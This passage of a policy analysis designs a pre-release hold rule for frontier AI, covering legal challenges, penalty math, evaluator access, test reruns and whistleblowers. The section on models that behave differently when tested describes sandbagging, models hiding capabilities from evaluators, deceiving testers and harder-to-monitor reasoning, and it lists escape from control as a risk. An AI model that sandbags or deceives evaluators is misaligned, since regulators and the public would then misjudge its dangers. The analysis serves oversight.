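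Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 involved laws more like AI safety reporting rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that a California law was likely unconstitutional in requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a requirement that online services assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material. The companies had to give those assessments only to state officials, but the court still treated them as compelled speech, so a rule that requires only confidential filing is safer in court but could still be struck down.

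A requirement to disclose incident logs or test scores would probably survive a legal challenge because these are factual enough. A requirement to state whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable is more vulnerable because it calls for a judgment. However, both 2024 cases involved judgments about other people's speech, and whether a model can break into a power station is more like an engineering question. SB 53 reduces the legal risk by letting each developer choose its own commitments, though this also invites weak ones.

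A ban on releasing unapproved models doesn't force anyone to speak, but a developer that publishes its model weights might argue that the ban is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from publishing without official permission. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel accepted that argument for the source code of encryption software, though the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Model weights are a weaker example of speech than source code because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

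If courts treated publishing weights as speech, a penalty default would be hard to defend in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to prove that a film could be banned and to get a judge's decision quickly. A penalty default puts the burden of proof on the developer and leaves the restriction in place until the developer meets it. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by restricting what an untested model may do, such as acting unsupervised on the internet or running a company's own research, and by setting a short deadline for a court to review any ban on publication.

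## A worked design for dangerous-capability information

Suppose a legislature wants to know, before a new AI model is released to the public, whether it could do serious harm, and decides to use a fallback rule. The example below uses illustrative dollar amounts and probabilities to show how the default, the exit and the penalty for lying must be set in relation to one another.

The rule covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the three state laws. A 120-day hold begins on the day training ends. During the hold, the developer may not release the model and may use it internally only to test it and make it safer. The developer may give outside evaluators access, since California's SB 53 does not count that as deploying a model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The hold costs the developer $2 million a day in lost business, so *D* is $240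 million.

The developer can end the hold early with a verified capability report. The report covers three dangers that SB 53 already lists in its definition of catastrophic risk:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

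The tests and the verification together cost $15 million. If they show the model is safe, the developer can release it as soon as the agency accepts the report. If they show it is dangerous, the developer must first spend $90 million on safeguards, such as better filters and a team that watches for misuse. *E* is therefore $15 million for a safe model and $105 million for a dangerous one.

A developer can tell the agency nothing and still release its model on day 121. An indefinite hold would prevent that, but it would amount to licensing, and officials and courts would probably find it harder to accept. The legislature could at least let the agency test any model still on hold.

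### Who reports?

| Chance that the hold really applies (*q*) | Expected cost of silence | Developer of a safe model | Developer of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $12 million | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 0.3 | $72 million | Reports | Stays silent |
| 0.9 | $216 million | Reports | Reports |

The developer of a safe model reports if *q* is above about 6 percent, while the developer of a dangerous one reports only if *q* is above about 44 percent.

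If the hold has a 0.3 chance of applying, the agency can infer that the silent developer has the dangerous model, but seven times out of ten that model still reaches the public with no delay and no safeguards. At 0.9, the developer builds the safeguards. A developer that has not tested its model also does best at 0.9 to test it and report the results, however bad it expects them to be.

*q* might be 0.3 if an official had to order each hold separately, and 0.9 if the statute imposed it automatically. Public launches are hard to hide, which helps, but somebody still has to read the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal requirement to assess models before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI is the government's AI testing centre.

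Including internal use in the hold makes a large difference. If the hold allowed internal use, and the developer could earn back $1.2 million a day that way, the hold would cost it only $96 million. Even at a *q* of 0.9, silence would then cost $86 million, so the developer of the dangerous model would stay silent rather than make a report that would cost it $105 million.

Slow reviews could also make the scheme fail. The hold stays in force while the agency reads a report, so a 30-day review adds $60 million to the cost of exit. At a *q* of 0.3, even the developer of a safe model would stay silent, because reporting would cost $75 million and staying silent would cost $72 million. At a *q* of 0.9, the developer of the dangerous model would also stay silent if the review took 56 days or more. The agency therefore needs a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and developers should be able to submit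 parts of the report before training ends. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

The rule is worth the money only if the safeguards reduce the chance of a disaster, however much the agency learns. If ten models finish training in a year and two are dangerous, the reports cost $150 million and the safeguards $180 million, for a total of $165 million per dangerous model. If each dangerous model could cause a disaster costing $50 billion, the rule would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that disaster by a third of a percentage point.

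### The price of a false report

The developer of the dangerous model could also spend $15 million on a report that falsely describes the model as safe, and skip the $90 million of safeguards. If nobody punishes lies, this is cheaper than silence even when *q* is only 0.3, and a stronger default widens the gap. If an agency enforced the hold strictly but never checked the reports, every report it received would describe the model as safe.

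Let *p* be the chance that the agency catches a false report, and *S* everything the developer then loses. An honest report costs $105 million, and a false one costs $15 million plus *pS*. The lie does not pay if

*pS* > $90 million.

If the agency catches a quarter of false reports, *S* must exceed $360 million. The default still matters, because at a *q* of 0.3 a sanction of that size would stop the developer from lying, but the developer would then stay silent, at a cost of $72 million. An honest report becomes the cheapest choice only when *q* is high.

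Most penalties in current law are far below $360 million. In the next table, one false report counts as one violation and one euro as one dollar.

| Law or bill | Largest penalty | Share of lies the agency would have to catch |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Even 100% would not be enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | Even 100% would not be enough |
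| EU, developer with €500 million turnover | €15 million | Even 100% would not be enough |
| EU, developer with €12 billion turnover | €360 million | More than 25% |
| EU, developer with €40 billion turnover | €1.2 billion | More than 7.5% |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), lie lasting a year | $365 million | About 25% |

Later amendments explain little of the gap. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that New York's original law allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer certain to pay $30 million would still have gained $60 million by lying.

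The European Commission can fine developers for negligent mistakes as well as deliberate ones, so it doesn't have to prove intent. The FRONTIER figure is less certain because a court would have to agree that a false report was a new violation every day until the developer corrected it. The July version allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the agency discovered the lie after three months, the total would be no more than about $90 million.

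These comparisons are a little unfair to the state laws, because their drafters were not trying to protect a rule with $90 million at stake. A developer caught lying would also lose customers and might face lawsuits from investors. For some companies, those losses would be far larger than any fine, but a developer with little reputation to lose has less to fear.

#### A sanction without an enormous fine

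The agency could reach most of the $360 million by applying the default. It could cancel the exit, make the developer withdraw the model for the 120 days it had avoided, and require the safeguards. At $2 million a day, the withdrawal would cost $240 million and the safeguards $90 million, so a fine of just over $30 million would be enough.

This works only if officials are willing to withdraw a model that many people already use. It also fails if the developer has let people download the weights, because neither a hold nor new safeguards would affect those copies. The fine would then have to make up the whole penalty. A developer worth $200 million could not pay it, so the agency would have to catch more than 45 percent of such a developer's lies or demand a deposit before release.

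Officials will also make mistakes. If the agency wrongly punishes 5 percent of honest reports, the sanction has to rise above $450 million to deter lying, and the risk of wrongful punishment adds more than $22 million to the expected cost of each honest report. A good-faith exception like SB 53's would reduce that risk if the rule lists the minimum steps that count as reasonable.

### Checking what developers report

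#### Access for outside evaluators

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreements are voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the hold, a developer would lose $2 million for every day its evaluators had not finished, so it would have good reason to help them.

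The developers also decide how much access outsiders get. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. But a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Either decision may have been reasonable, but a regulator should not have to depend on what developers decide.

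The agency could judge whether evaluators had enough access by adapting a formula from *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which borrows ideas from banking regulation. The formula multiplies the hours each evaluator spends attacking the model by weights for independence and access, then adds up the results. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it, 0.4 for a connection with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for ordinary use from outside.

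If the agency required 300 weighted hours, a fully independent team with access to the internals would need 300 real hours, and one with ordinary access would need 1,500. The developer would therefore save time and money by being open. Mehta describes the weights as placeholders and would discount hours that repeat what other evaluators have done. Hours also don't measure skill, so 1,500 hours of questions from people who know no biology would reveal little about biological weapons.

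Illinois's audit law has some useful rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law also lets developers restrict note-taking and stop auditors from removing copies. This protects secrets and hazardous details, but an evaluator who cannot keep a transcript may be unable to prove later what it contained. To prevent this, the agency could store a sealed copy of the transcript.

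Latham & Watkins expect few people to qualify as auditors at first, because few have both audit experience and an understanding of AI safety. For the same reason, a verified report could cost more than $15 million in the early years.

#### Repeat tests

The agency can also rerun some of the developer's tests. If a developer has falsified 20 results out of 200, and the agency reruns five at random, it has a 41 percent chance of picking at least one false result. If it reruns 20, the chance is 89 percent. It would have to run each test several times, since even an honest developer's scores vary from run to run.

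However, rerunning a weak test gives the same weak result, so the agency should keep some tests of its own that developers have never seen. These tests should stay secret because a model may have been trained on published ones, and developers have not disclosed enough about their training data to rule that out.

#### Models that behave differently when tested

An honest developer can still file a wrong report if its model conceals what it can do. Research from 2024 showed that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which researchers call sandbagging. Mehta cites this as one reason reliable testing has become harder.

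For example, a model might complete 60% of dangerous tasks when it does not detect that it is being tested, but only 20% when it does. If it detects the test in half the tasks, it scores 40%. An agency that treated any score below 50% as safe would approve the model, although nobody at the company had lied.

Two cases from 2026 suggest why a short test before release may not be enough. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's 24-hour review. This does not show that the model was hiding anything, because weeks of use create many more situations than one day of tests. In the second case, OpenAI lost one way of noticing when a model suspects it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment (how well its aims match what its developer intends) when it released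 the model, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring. However, a developer that relies on a model's alignment needs some way to check it.

Evaluators can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary work and compare the scores with those from obvious tests. A large difference is a warning even if both scores are low. If they are allowed to retrain the model, they can also reward it for succeeding, which may bring out abilities it was holding back. Finally, they can watch the model do routine work in a sealed environment. Each week of observation costs the developer $14 million under the hold, so the agency should reserve it for models whose other results look suspicious.

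The report should also include any attempt by the model to deceive its testers. Under SB 53, such deception is not a reportable incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion makes sense for incident reports, because developers run many such tests, but here it would leave out some of the best evidence about whether to trust the model's other scores.

#### What employees know

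If four employees know that a report is false and each has a 10 percent chance of telling the agency, the agency has a 34 percent chance of hearing about it. If better protection doubles each employee's chance of telling, the agency's chance of hearing rises to 59 percent.

SB 53 has a strong rule on retaliation. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the rule protects only staff who work on the risk of serious incidents, and an analysis for the California Legislature notes that an amendment removed protection for contractors. New York dropped its protections for AI workers entirely, according to Cooley.

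The agency should choose whom to question instead of relying on volunteers. For each report, it could question several employees and contractors separately under oath. This would work well for exposing lies and concealed results. It would do less about wishful thinking, because staff who sincerely believe a weak test was adequate will say so.

#### Penalties for selective reporting

A developer can mislead an agency with real test results by submitting only the favorable ones. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs the test five times, the model has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once.

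The rule should therefore make developers register each test before they run it, including the number of runs and when they will stop. Martino Lena lists the decision to stop testing among the judgments that shape a safety claim, and developers can easily decide to stop after a good result. They should also report how many tasks the model completed, failed and refused, since the score can depend heavily on how they count refusals. If the agency later finds that a developer left out a relevant result, it should treat the omission as a false report and apply the same sanction.

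Each added check reduces the sanction the agency needs. The table assumes that outside evaluators alone catch a quarter of false reports, and it uses the chances of detection calculated above for the other checks.

| Checks in use | Chance of catching a false report | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | 25% | More than $360 million |
| Evaluators and four employees who know | 51% | More than $177 million |
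| Evaluators, employees and five repeat tests | 71% | More than $127 million |

The real gain would probably be smaller, because these figures treat the checks as independent. A developer skilled enough to fool its evaluators may also have kept the truth from most of its staff. Still, better checks are a safer choice than a bigger fine, because they also protect honest developers from false accusations.

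### Where the rule could break down

A $15 million report may be too expensive for a small firm. If the hold costs a small developer $100,000 a day, *D* is $12 million, which is less than the cost of the report, so the developer will stay silent even if its model is harmless and the hold is certain to apply. At a *q* of 0.9, reporting would have to cost it less than $10.8 million to be worthwhile. The agency could offer such firms a cheaper standard test or pay part of the bill.

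But exempting every company with low revenue would be a mistake, because some well-funded laboratories have nothing to sell yet. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* gives Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as an example. According to Cooley, New York's original law avoided this problem by covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total, but the amended law uses revenue instead. Revenue is the better guide to whether a developer needs help paying for the report, but whether its model could be dangerous is easier to judge from spending on computing.

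A developer might also move abroad, so the hold should apply to anyone who supplies a model to customers in the country, wherever it was trained. A company could still train a model overseas and use it there for its own research, which no single country can prevent. Mehta proposes common minimum standards, starting with the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction, and mutual recognition between regulators. Recognition would also reduce a developer's cost of honest reporting from $45 million for separate reports to three governments to $15 million for one report that all three accepted.

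Officials can watch for these problems and others from the first year.

| Failure | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate reports | Reports on different models share the same wording and contain few numbers | Keep the hold in place until the developer supplies results for every registered test |
| Untested models | Developers wait out the 120 days, or report only a few easy tests | Make the hold more certain before making it longer, and let the agency test models on hold |
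| Secret internal use | Computing records show heavy use during the hold, or staff describe it | Inspect computing records and protect employees and contractors who come forward |
| Relocation | Developers train or launch new models abroad first | Apply the hold to sales in the country and accept equally strict foreign reports |
| Burdens on small firms | Small developers with harmless models sit out the whole hold or leave the market | Offer a cheap standard test and pay part of the cost for firms with low revenue |
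| Leaks of hazardous detail | Dangerous methods appear in published reports or court files | Let evaluators read the details on site, keep copies sealed and publish only the conclusions |
| Regulators who never apply the default | Silent developers launch before day 120, or the agency accepts every report | Start the hold by statute, publish the number of models held and released early, and let outsiders sue |
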